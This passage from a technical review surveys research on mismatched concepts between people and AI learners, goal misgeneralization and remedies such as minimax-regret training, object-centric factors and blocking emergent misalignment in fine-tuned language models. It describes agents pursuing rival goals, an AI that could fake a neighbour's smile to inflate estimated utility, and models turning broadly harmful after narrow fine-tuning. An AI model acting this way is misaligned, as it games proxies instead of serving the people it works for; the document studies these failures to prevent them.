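Fitting the matrix also required test results from many trained agents, and its entries may depend on details missing from the list of features. For example, if the agents did detect objects through the green channel, a matrix fitted on a white floor could give wrong predictions on a black one, even with the same colours, shapes and rewards.

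## What happens when the human and the agent divide the world differently?

When a learner doesn't receive a reward from its environment, it may have to work out what a person wants from what the person does. A standard approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. But the person also divides the world into factors and plans in terms of them. If the learner is wrong about that division, it can draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants, even from good data.

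### A person with a simpler map

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman called Alice who is looking for coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is surrounded by buildings. Some are unlocked, so she could walk through them. She doesn't know this and goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

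Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption. Given a path ζ, it estimates the reward function R by

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

and calculates P(ζ | R) as if the person planned with the true transition function T. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward together with the person's construal, T̃, which is a simplified version of how the world works:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

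In Alice's construal, locked and unlocked buildings are the same thing, so she has merged factors.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose Alice walks through three neighbourhoods. In the first, she can reach both the bakery and the restaurant by ordinary streets, and she goes to the bakery. In the other two, she can reach the bakery only through unlocked buildings, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume she picks her favourite 90 per cent of the time when she thinks she can reach both.

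| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| bakery | yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| fast food | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| bakery | no | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| fast food | no | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

Suppose two observers start with no opinion. The one who considers only the first two rows gives a 10 per cent probability to "prefers the bakery", and the one who considers all four gives it 83 per cent. Without the first neighbourhood, the second observer would give it only 36 per cent, because someone who thinks she has no choice reveals nothing about her preferences.

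Rane and colleagues ran a fuller version on three grids, using whole paths as evidence. Both methods did well when the simulated walker understood the shortcuts. When the walker didn't understand them and preferred the goal behind the buildings, the standard method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one.

They also show that a learner that ignores construals loses at most γ|R|ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² times the largest total error in the person's transition probabilities. This bound can be too loose to be informative. If Alice thinks a doorway is a wall, that error is 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 180, although no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. The simulations are better evidence that ignoring construals loses reward.

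People seem to be good at this kind of inference. When 100 participants watched the same paths, 98 or 99 per cent identified the preferred goal in three of the four scenarios, and 70 per cent did so in the hard one. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and 0.757 with the standard one. However, each correlation rests on four scenarios, and the instructions explained that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to the shortcuts. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about another person's concepts when prompted, but not how often they do so unprompted.

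*Concept Alignment*, a later position paper by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), argues that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can attempt to align values. "Before" is a little strong, since the joint model infers both at once. That model also had a short list of construals, which the researchers knew in advance, and they acknowledge that real settings have countless more features.

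### A robot that lacks the relevant feature

The person can also care about a factor that the learner doesn't have. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people's pushes. In the paper's example, a woman pushes the arm to keep it farther from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also changes the cup's distance from the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

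The usual update rule explains why. The robot gives each feature a cost weight, and after a push it changes the weights by

θ′ = θ − α[Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path)]

where Φ adds up each feature along a path and α is a learning rate. Suppose the push lowers the summed distance from the table by 2, and α is 0.1. The cost of being far from the table rises by 0.2, and the robot plans its later movements accordingly. Distance from the woman has no weight, so the credit for her correction goes to a feature that happened to change with it. Further pushes that also lower the cup would strengthen the mistake.

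Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to change the features the robot knows. They calculate

β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the person's push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed those features as much, and k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. If the squared strength of the push was 26 when 1 would have been enough, β is 0.14. If it was 1.5, β is 7. A low value suggests that the person was correcting something else, so the robot learns little or nothing from the push.

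In a study with 12 participants, this method significantly reduced errors when the robot lacked the relevant feature and made no significant difference when the robot had it. Participants also reported less unintended learning. The method keeps the robot from learning something false about tables, but it doesn't teach the robot to keep its distance from people.

A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), extends the idea to full demonstrations. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of staying away from a person's body, which none of these features captured, it spread its beliefs almost evenly over all the possible goals, with the lowest confidence. So a missing feature doesn't have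 to produce a wrong goal if the learner allows for all its candidate goals being wrong.

They also identify a serious limitation, which is that a learner with many features can usually find some combination that explains a person's behaviour fairly well, and it may treat the remaining error as noise. Adding features therefore makes a missing one harder to detect until the person has given enough varied input that no combination fits it all.

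Once a robot detects that it is missing a feature, it can ask a person to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person guides the robot from states where the missing feature is strong to states where it is weak. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to its reward function. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) reports that the resulting reward generalises better than one learned directly from the raw state.

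This takes human effort, which Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, consider necessary for better alignment. After reviewing over 100 papers, they propose measuring the mismatch by how badly the best linear transformation of the robot's representation reproduces the person's, with a penalty for extra dimensions. This measure can distinguish descriptions that contain the same information. In the example with red and blue squares and circles, suppose that each factor is coded as +1 or −1, and that the person uses colour and shape while the robot uses colour and match. Shape is then the product of the robot's two factors, which no linear transformation can recover, so the robot's description counts as misaligned although it identifies every object.

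### Telling the learner what doesn't matter

Giving the learner more features has its own risk, because some of them will be surplus factors. The problem also affects learning from comparisons, where people say which of two behaviours they prefer. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that rewards learned this way failed to produce desirable behaviour on three benchmark tasks. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) points out that response length can be a spurious factor of this kind in reward models for language models.

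A person could prune the irrelevant factors by hand, but recent methods use language instead. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot learns how to carry a mug from demonstrations and instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The state consists of 19 numbers, including the positions of the robot's hand, the laptop and the person. A language model marks each number as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0). During training, the method adds random noise to one number at a time and penalises the reward model by

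∑ⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with noise in j) − r(s)|

so the reward learns to ignore whatever the language model marked as irrelevant. The method predicted people's preferences up to 15 per cent better than an earlier language-based one, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

The researchers also tried setting the irrelevant numbers to zero. This worked with perfect masks but did poorly with masks from the language model. A number set to zero by mistake becomes a missing factor, whereas the demonstrations can outweigh a mistaken penalty.

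Such mistakes were common when instructions were vague. In a test with simple preferences and clear instructions, the language model found all the relevant numbers, but about a fifth of the numbers it selected were irrelevant. Given only "Stay away" or "Table", it missed 9 per cent of the relevant numbers, and nearly half of its selections were wrong. When it first compared the demonstration with the shortest path and guessed what the person meant, the share of wrong selections fell to about 30 per cent, but it missed 12 per cent of the relevant numbers.

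Another method asks people for reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, consider a person who always prefers that a robot pick up a large red box instead of a small blue one. The comparisons fit "large" and "red" equally well, but the person can add, "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns this reason into a direction ψ in the space where the reward model represents behaviour. The method then splits each behaviour's representation φ into a part along that direction,

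φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

and a remainder. It trains the model to explain the preference mainly through the first part.

In tests that included swapping the colours, reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines. This is encouraging, but the stated reason doesn't fully explain it. If size and colour always coincide in training, the network could still compute the "large" part from the box's colour and satisfy the training objective. So the improvement must depend partly on the network's biases or on other variety in the data.

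### Values that refer to a person's own model

So far, someone has known which factor was missing or irrelevant. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* concerns a harder case, in which what a person values may correspond to nothing in the learner's model. The essay treats the person as an ideal Bayesian reasoner with a causal model of the world. The person chooses the action a that maximises

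E[u(X) | do(a)]

where X is the set of variables in the person's model and u is a utility function. Most of these variables are latent, which means that the person infers them instead of observing them. People see light and hear sound, but they care about trees, cars and other people's happiness.

Suppose you want your neighbour to be happy. You think there is a 50 per cent chance that they are, and that they smile 90 per cent of the time when happy and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. If you see them smile, your estimate that they are happy rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82 per cent. An AI system could produce the same rise by getting your neighbour to smile for a photograph. Your estimate of your utility would go up, but your neighbour would be no happier.

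To do better, the system has to optimise your neighbour's happiness itself, so it has to find what "happiness" in your model corresponds to in its own. Its model might have a hundred variables for brain chemistry and none for happiness. There may also be no correct match. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The system could use that person's model, but its predictions would then be wrong wherever the model is wrong. A better model may contain no ghosts, which would leave the utility function without inputs.

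Watching the person won't solve this, because their behaviour depends on their estimates and so can't reveal how they value the difference between an estimate and the truth. It also can't show how much they care about strangers their choices don't affect. Asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds has a similar flaw. People would rank a world low if they saw mass graves in the news, and the system might learn that they prefer killings that go unreported.

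Wentworth's argument is about what it means to learn someone's values, so it would apply even to a learner with unlimited data. But it doesn't show the problem is always severe. Wentworth accepts that a concept such as "tree" refers to a real pattern, which even an alien mind could recognise because examining one tree helps predict others.

### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent can face the same problem with its own goal. A programmer might define a goal in terms of atoms, and the agent might later adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. One could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which don't change with the model. De Blanc rejects this because we want the agent to affect the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy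 for those effects.

The proposed method looks for a translation φ that assigns each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states under that distribution. The method also uses a second translation, from old to new, and chooses both so that each model's transitions and observations, once translated, match the other's as closely as possible.

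De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes that the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end, but then learns that there are five. The best translation from ten runs of the search was:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cells in the old model |
|---|---|
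| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The goal is preserved, since only cell 5 gets a utility of 1. The ends are easy to match because the agent can recognise them. A goal in the middle is preserved less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 2, new cell 2 would have a utility of 1 and new cell 3 about 0.5, although the original goal didn't include partial utilities.

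A translation loses more when the new model is coarser. Suppose an agent starts with five cells, wants to stand in the middle one, and then switches to the four-cell model. De Blanc's second translation gives the two inner cells utilities of 0.270 and 0.283. The corridor is symmetrical, so this difference must be an accident of the search, but an agent that maximised utility would still always go to the cell with the higher value.

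The method therefore preserves a goal when the states that matter differ from other states in what the agent can do or observe there. It blurs distinctions that have no close equivalent in the other model. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it covers only models with finitely many states and becomes intractable for large models.

### Do capable learners converge on the same concepts?

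These problems would be much smaller if capable learners tended to arrive at the same abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell think such learners largely do. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already divide the world in roughly the right way. They also cite human-interpretable structure inside neural networks and successes in merging parts of different networks.

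Their theory suggests a reason. Consider 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. The first 500 and the last 500 give about the same estimate of the bias, and once you know the bias, seeing one half doesn't help you predict the other. A learner that can store only a little about the first half and has to predict the second should therefore record the bias and little else. But there isn't always a variable like the bias, which can be estimated from either half and accounts for everything the halves share.

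Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence was an artefact of how similarity was measured. Some similarity scores rise with a network's width even when two representations are unrelated. Taking the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the scores further, especially for deep networks.

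They therefore shuffled the pairing of images and texts to find out what scores chance would produce, and corrected for it. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between a global similarity score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A local measure, based on whether two networks agree on an input's ten nearest neighbours, kept a correlation of about 0.85. So more capable models agree more on which things are alike, but there is little evidence that their representations converge as a whole.

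Other evidence is mixed too. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models organise concepts similarly to humans, but could be better at abstract reasoning and at connecting concepts to the physical world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found agreement mostly in how language models process their input, and less in how they reason from it. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), which suggests that shared architecture explains some of the similarity. These figures deserve some caution because they come from the type of global score that Gröger and colleagues found to be unreliable. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that, without a better account of what makes a representation be about something, researchers could mistake a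 spurious correlation for a shared picture of reality.

Even perfect similarity scores wouldn't show that two networks have the same factors. The earlier images of two balls can be described by the two heights or by their scaled sum and difference. Switching between these descriptions only rotates the space, so every distance and every nearest neighbour stays the same. Two networks that used different descriptions would therefore get perfect similarity scores, but "raise the left ball" would be a single-factor goal only in the network that used the heights.

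But suppose the strong version of the hypothesis is true and every capable learner has the factors people use. Missing and merged factors would then be rare, and the pointers problem would be easier because most of a person's concepts would have a counterpart in the agent's model. The agent would still have surplus factors, so its goal could attach to the wrong factor. For example, the mouse often went to the corner even though its network represented the location of the cheese. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) likewise compares errors in learned rewards to the CoinRun agent that runs right instead of getting the coin.

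Such an error would be easier to correct if the human and the agent shared concepts. A reason like "because it is the large box" works only if the agent has a factor that corresponds to "large". If it does, a person could name the intended goal, but someone would still have to notice that the comparisons or rewards fit more than one goal.

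## What helps more: better factors or more varied training situations?

When the training rewards fit both the intended goal and a rival one, designers can add situations that distinguish the two, so that pursuing the rival goal earns less reward during training. They can also change the factors, so that the rival goal becomes harder to express or the intended one easier. Langosco and colleagues added distinguishing situations by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels. Delfosse and colleagues changed the factors by deleting the opponent from the Pong agent's list of objects.

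### Average reward and worst-case regret

The first route has the more developed theory. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model training as a set of levels, such as mazes with different walls and cheese positions, and compare an intended goal R with a rival goal R′. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy best for R′ is also best for R. It is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy best for R′ falls more than C short of the best possible reward under R. In their model, a small share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing.

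The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the reward it misses there:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the expected total reward under the intended goal, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training tries to maximise the average reward over the training levels, which is equivalent to minimising the average regret. Minimax regret training instead tries to minimise the regret in the worst level. Real training only gets close to either target, so the theory allows a tolerance ε.

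Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that one training maze in 100 has the cheese away from the corner. One mouse always runs to the corner, which lowers its reward by 0.9 in those mazes. Another always goes for the cheese but dawdles a little, which lowers its reward by 0.015 in every maze.

| Mouse | Regret with cheese in the corner | Regret with cheese elsewhere | Average regret in training | Worst regret |
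|---|---|---|---|---|
| runs to the corner | 0 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| goes for the cheese, slowly | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The mouse with the wrong goal has lower average regret than the slow mouse. With a tolerance of 0.02, both count as nearly optimal on average, but only the slow mouse does in the worst case. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 per cent of the mazes in deployment, the mouse with the wrong goal loses 0.81 on average, while the slow mouse still loses 0.015.

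Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. When α is at most ε, some policy that is nearly optimal in training pursues the rival goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC there. But a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The second result holds because some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore on average over any mix.

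The first result shows that a bad policy can pass, but it doesn't show that training will find one, because the theory leaves out the learner's inductive biases. A perfect maximiser of average reward would also go for the cheese, as long as training included any distinguishing levels.

Defining the worst case by regret rather than reward matters because an adversary that picks the levels with the lowest reward can pick mazes where walls block off the cheese. When the researchers tried this, unsolvable mazes made up about 80 per cent of the adversary's store in most runs, compared with 18 per cent of the ordinary corner mazes, and the agents failed to become competent even in ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has a regret of 0, so an adversary that picks levels with high regret would not favour it.

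### Letting an adversary choose the levels

In practice, a program acts as the adversary while the agent trains. The simpler of two methods stores 4,096 levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them. The other, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. Both have to estimate the best possible reward in a level. A realistic estimate is the highest reward the agent has earned there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best possible reward exactly with a search algorithm.

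In the mazes with cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of the training levels to be distinguishing levels. All the regret-based methods learned the intended goal with 1 per cent. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The methods did less well with realistic estimates. In the game of keys and chests, distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely earns a high reward in them by chance. The highest reward earned so far then underestimates the best possible reward, and the level appears to offer little to gain. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. The exact calculation compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level, which nobody could do for an open-ended task.

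Some agents also missed the cheese in certain squares, though they found it nearly everywhere else. The simpler method can only replay levels that have come up at least once, so it can't help when α is 0. ACCEL could help in that case, but only when its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

Training took about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese games, and 110 instead of 60 in the game with keys and chests, because the agent also has to play levels just to measure its regret. The extra time was moderate in these very small worlds, but doubling the training time of a large model would be expensive.

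### What variety can't supply

The guarantee covers only levels that the generator can produce. If a generator draws every object as either a red square or a blue circle, an agent that pursues red things has no regret in any level, so an adversary has nothing to amplify, whatever mix it selects. Likewise, if a Pong generator varied only the serve, the opponent would still follow the ball.

Partial variety is sometimes enough. In one test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the cheese move only within a region around the corner. In some cases the regret-based methods produced mice that found cheese anywhere in the maze, but ordinary training failed for every region size tested.

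The theory also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This is a strong assumption, because designers are most likely to overlook errors in situations that rarely occur. If the written reward were wrong in a few unusual levels, an agent that did what the designers wanted would show high regret there. The adversary would then present those levels more often, and the agent would be trained out of the intended behaviour.

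Third, the proof assumes that a single policy is optimal in every level, which is possible only if the agent's own factors let it tell the levels apart. An agent that perceives colour but not shape, for example, can't tell whether a red object or a blue one is the square. If it has to pick the square and picks the red object with probability p, its regret is 1 − p when the red object is the square and p when the blue one is. Its worst-case regret is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Minimax regret would therefore make an agent that confidently pursued red things choose at random instead, which is safer but doesn't give it the intended goal.

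Both kinds of remedy helped in one of the maze experiments. The cheese usually lay on a dish, and the agent's input was a stack of yes-or-no grids, one of which marked the cheese. The researchers varied how many identical grids marked the dish (six in their main experiments), though the extra copies added no information. With a single dish grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust when there were few distinguishing levels. With more copies, ordinary training became much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before.

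This is unusually direct evidence that the form of the factors can change the learned goal, because the mazes, the reward and the available information stayed the same. It is also evidence that enough well-chosen variety can outweigh a bad choice of factors, at least when the agent has the factor it needs.

### Recovering the rules of a game

A more ambitious way to improve the factors is to give the agent a model of what causes what. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* introduces a tool for this called COMET, which works in four steps:

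1. It detects the objects in each image and records properties such as position and size.
2. It searches for a short formula that links each property to a value in the game's memory. The ball's height, for example, might equal one memory value minus 14.
3. It searches for the rule that updates each of those values. If a rule involves a new value, such as the ball's speed, COMET looks for the rule behind that one too.
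4. A language model labels the values with their probable meanings.

The researchers tested the method on two Atari games, using about 8,000 steps of human play. In Freeway, it learned that some cars move at every step and others only every third or fourth. In Pong, it found the values for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed, but it also set the opponent's speed equal to the ball's vertical speed. The opponent actually moves towards the ball's height, which usually gives the same result but takes a longer formula to express.

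If someone froze the ball below the opponent, the real opponent would keep moving down, but the one in COMET's model would stop. So a method meant to protect agents from accidental regularities learned one itself, in the game that motivated it. The researchers propose to let COMET change memory values and observe the effects, which they had so far done by hand to check its results. This would add distinguishing situations for the model instead of the agent.

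COMET needs access to a program's internal memory, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. The paper also doesn't report training an agent on these models, so it doesn't show that a causal model leads an agent to the intended goal.

### Turning text into objects and attributes

For tasks described in words, a language model can do the factoring. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, present StateFactory, which rewrites each observation as a list of objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is "on the table". It does the same for the goal. The predicted reward is then a measure of how well the two lists match. For each object in the goal, StateFactory finds the object in the scene with the highest value of

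(similarity of identity) × (average similarity of attributes)

and it averages these values over all the objects in the goal.

The researchers tested this on 2,454 recorded attempts at tasks in five text environments, where the true reward is the progress made so far. They scored predictions by their EPIC distance from the true rewards, which here equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. The distance is 0 for perfect correlation and about 0.71 for no correlation. Among the methods that used neither such structure nor training on these tasks, asking the same language model directly for a score worked best.

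| Environment | Language model's direct score | StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| household tasks | 0.366 | 0.285 |
| science experiments | 0.391 | 0.288 |
| online shopping | 0.374 | 0.286 |
| stacking blocks | 0.363 | 0.427 |
| text adventures | 0.115 | 0.201 |
| average | 0.322 | 0.297 |

The average gain is modest, equivalent to a rise in correlation from about 0.79 to 0.82, and StateFactory was worse in two of the five environments. The effect of finer factors within the method is clearer. Comparing the goal with raw observations gave a distance of 0.57, which fell to 0.43 with a text summary, 0.35 with whole objects, and 0.30 with objects split into attributes. Shen and colleagues explain the last step with a blue mug on a table. In this report's terms, describing the mug as a whole object merges two factors, colour and location, so the colour obscures a change of location.

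The same study allows a rare direct comparison of factors and variety, because it also tested reward models trained on examples. Those trained in a single environment had distances between 0.476 and 0.597 across all five environments, and their error rose by an average of 138 per cent in environments they hadn't seen. A model trained on all five had a distance of 0.282, slightly better than StateFactory, although it used a much smaller language model (1.5 billion parameters instead of 20 billion). Good factors therefore did much better than training data that left out some of the test environments, and slightly worse than data that covered them all.

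Better reward predictions also helped an agent choose actions. Its success rate rose from 34 to 56 per cent on household tasks and from 23 to 35 per cent on science experiments. But StateFactory receives the goal as a sentence, so it doesn't have to infer it from rewards. Much of its protection against surplus factors may come from that sentence, which names the attributes that matter.

### Object slots in robots and world models

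Evidence from agents that see images is more mixed. In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) trained simulated robot arms to imitate expert movements. One arm used an encoder that divides the image into slots, roughly one for each object. Another used R3M, an encoder that summarises the whole image and was pretrained on videos of people. The first task was to push a red cube to a target among other objects.

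| Test | Success with slots | Success with R3M |
|---|---|---|
| same kinds of scene as in training | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| new colours for the other objects | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| new background colours | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| new sizes for the other objects | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The slots helped a lot with new colours, as expected if they keep the cube's properties separate from its neighbours'. But R3M still did better in the other two changed settings. In a second task, lifting the cube to a set position, the robot with slots succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts and the one with R3M never succeeded. Neither robot could put the cube in a bin. The robots' encoders also differed in size and training data, not only in their factors. A low success rate doesn't show whether a robot skilfully pushed the wrong object or just pushed badly.

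Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that learns to predict how each object will move and uses those predictions to practise. It averaged 12.4 on eight navigation tasks, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, a strong agent that represents each scene as a whole. Tests that removed parts of the system on two of the tasks showed that predicting objects separately added only a little to the score. The component that estimates each object's relevance and directs the agent's attention accordingly added much more.

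Selecting the right objects therefore seems more important than just having objects. But the component that selects them learns relevance from the same training as the rest of the agent. If the opponent's paddle always predicts reward as well as the ball does, nothing in the method would make the component select the ball over the paddle. The study measured only performance, so it doesn't show which goal the agents learned.

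### Using objects to vary the data

An older method combines the two families. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) concerns agents that copy an expert's recorded actions. In Pong, one such agent came to rely on the score display, which changes along with the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. An agent trained with the display covered did well whether or not the display was visible later.

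The OREO method hides parts of the image at random, so no one has to notice the problem first, as they must to cover the display. A separate network first learns to label each region of the image with one of 512 codes, and regions that show similar things tend to get similar codes. During training, OREO drops each code with a probability of one half, which removes every region with that code. The agent can't depend on any one kind of object, because that kind is often missing.

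The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games after adding a number to the screen that showed the expert's previous action, a spurious factor that is easy to learn. On a scale where 100 per cent is human level, the mean score rose from 73.2 per cent for plain copying to 105.6 per cent with OREO, but the median rose only from 44.1 to 51.2 per cent. Hiding random blocks of the image features, without regard to objects, gave a mean of 91.7 per cent. Training took six hours instead of three.

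A further comparison on eight of the games separates the effect of the factors from the effect of how OREO uses them. Plain copying scored 70.8 per cent. An agent given the coded image as its input scored only 41.3 per cent, apparently because the codes leave out fine detail. When the codes were used only to decide what to hide, which varied what the agent saw, the score was 100.1 per cent.

OREO doesn't identify which objects cause the expert's actions, so it hides useful and useless ones equally often. It also can't hide objects separately if they share a code. The two paddles in Pong get the same or similar codes, and if the codes are the same, the agent never sees its own paddle without the opponent's.

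### Directions inside a language model

In a language model, the closest thing to a factor is often a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern in the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers can test remedies at this level on a problem called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong financial advice, may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The examples fit both "give bad financial advice" and "be harmful". The model is trained to copy text, without rewards, so this is a parallel to goal misgeneralization and not a clear case of it.

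Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, try to block the broader lesson. They compare a model before and after it becomes misaligned and list the internal features that changed most. Then they keep those that work in both directions: strengthening the feature makes the original model misbehave, and reversing the change repairs the misaligned one. When they fine-tune a fresh copy, they add a penalty

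λ ∑ₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is the strength of feature k, zₖ⁰ is its strength in the original model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Features that weaken with misalignment get the reverse penalty. The model is free to change in every other way.

Constraining the model's internal representations in this way reduced emergent misalignment by 93 per cent, averaged over six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4 per cent. But misalignment could return with enough further training, and the researchers found signs that the model had shifted to other features or layers. Blocking one surplus factor leaves the training data as ambiguous as before, so the model can learn to rely on another. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed a related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, which also constrains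 internal representations during training.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared changes to the training method with changes to the data. One of the training-method changes adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction. This worked well at preventing emergent misalignment when the model learned from examples, but under reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all.

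The best method overall was to mix in ordinary question-and-answer pairs, chosen by the score

(L₁ − L₀) / (L₀ + ε)

where L₀ measures how surprising the answer is to an aligned model, L₁ is the average for several misaligned ones, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low values of L₀ from dominating. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to the aligned model but not to the others. These pairs are the textual equivalent of distinguishing situations. Pairs chosen at random worked less well and made the model's answers less coherent. The researchers also had to remove refusals from the selection, since a model that saw too many of them gave more incoherent answers to general questions.

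Variety did better in this comparison, but the steering method Kaczér and colleagues tested is cruder than blocking selected features. The two studies used different training data and measures, so their results can't show whether blocking or selected data works better. Both methods also need misaligned models for comparison, so someone must have already seen the failure.

### Which remedy for which mismatch?

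For surplus factors, varied situations usually help more. An adversary can search for high regret even if no one has identified the rival goal, but someone has to identify a factor before pruning or blocking it. For links that come from an agent's own habits, the advantage scores that Suau studied are an easier option, as long as the agent sometimes leaves its usual path.

When factors are missing or merged, the agent needs better factors, unless it can form new ones itself. Providing better factors mostly takes knowledge and labour. COMET needs access to a program's memory, StateFactory needs a capable language model at every step, and pruning needs a person who understands the game. When a goal is spread over several interacting factors, either better factors or more varied training situations can help.

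Each remedy also makes the other easier to apply. Suppose the designers want the agent to seek squares and can change an object's shape without changing anything else. They show it a red square with a reward of 1 and an otherwise identical red circle with a reward of 0. This pair rules out every goal that ignores shape, whether it depends on colour, size, position or something nobody has thought of, because all of those stayed the same while the reward changed. A goal such as "red squares" would survive, but a rewarded blue square would rule that out. The designers need a generator with a separate control for shape to build such pairs. The agent must be able to represent shape to learn from them, and it has to meet them often enough for the lost reward to affect what it learns.
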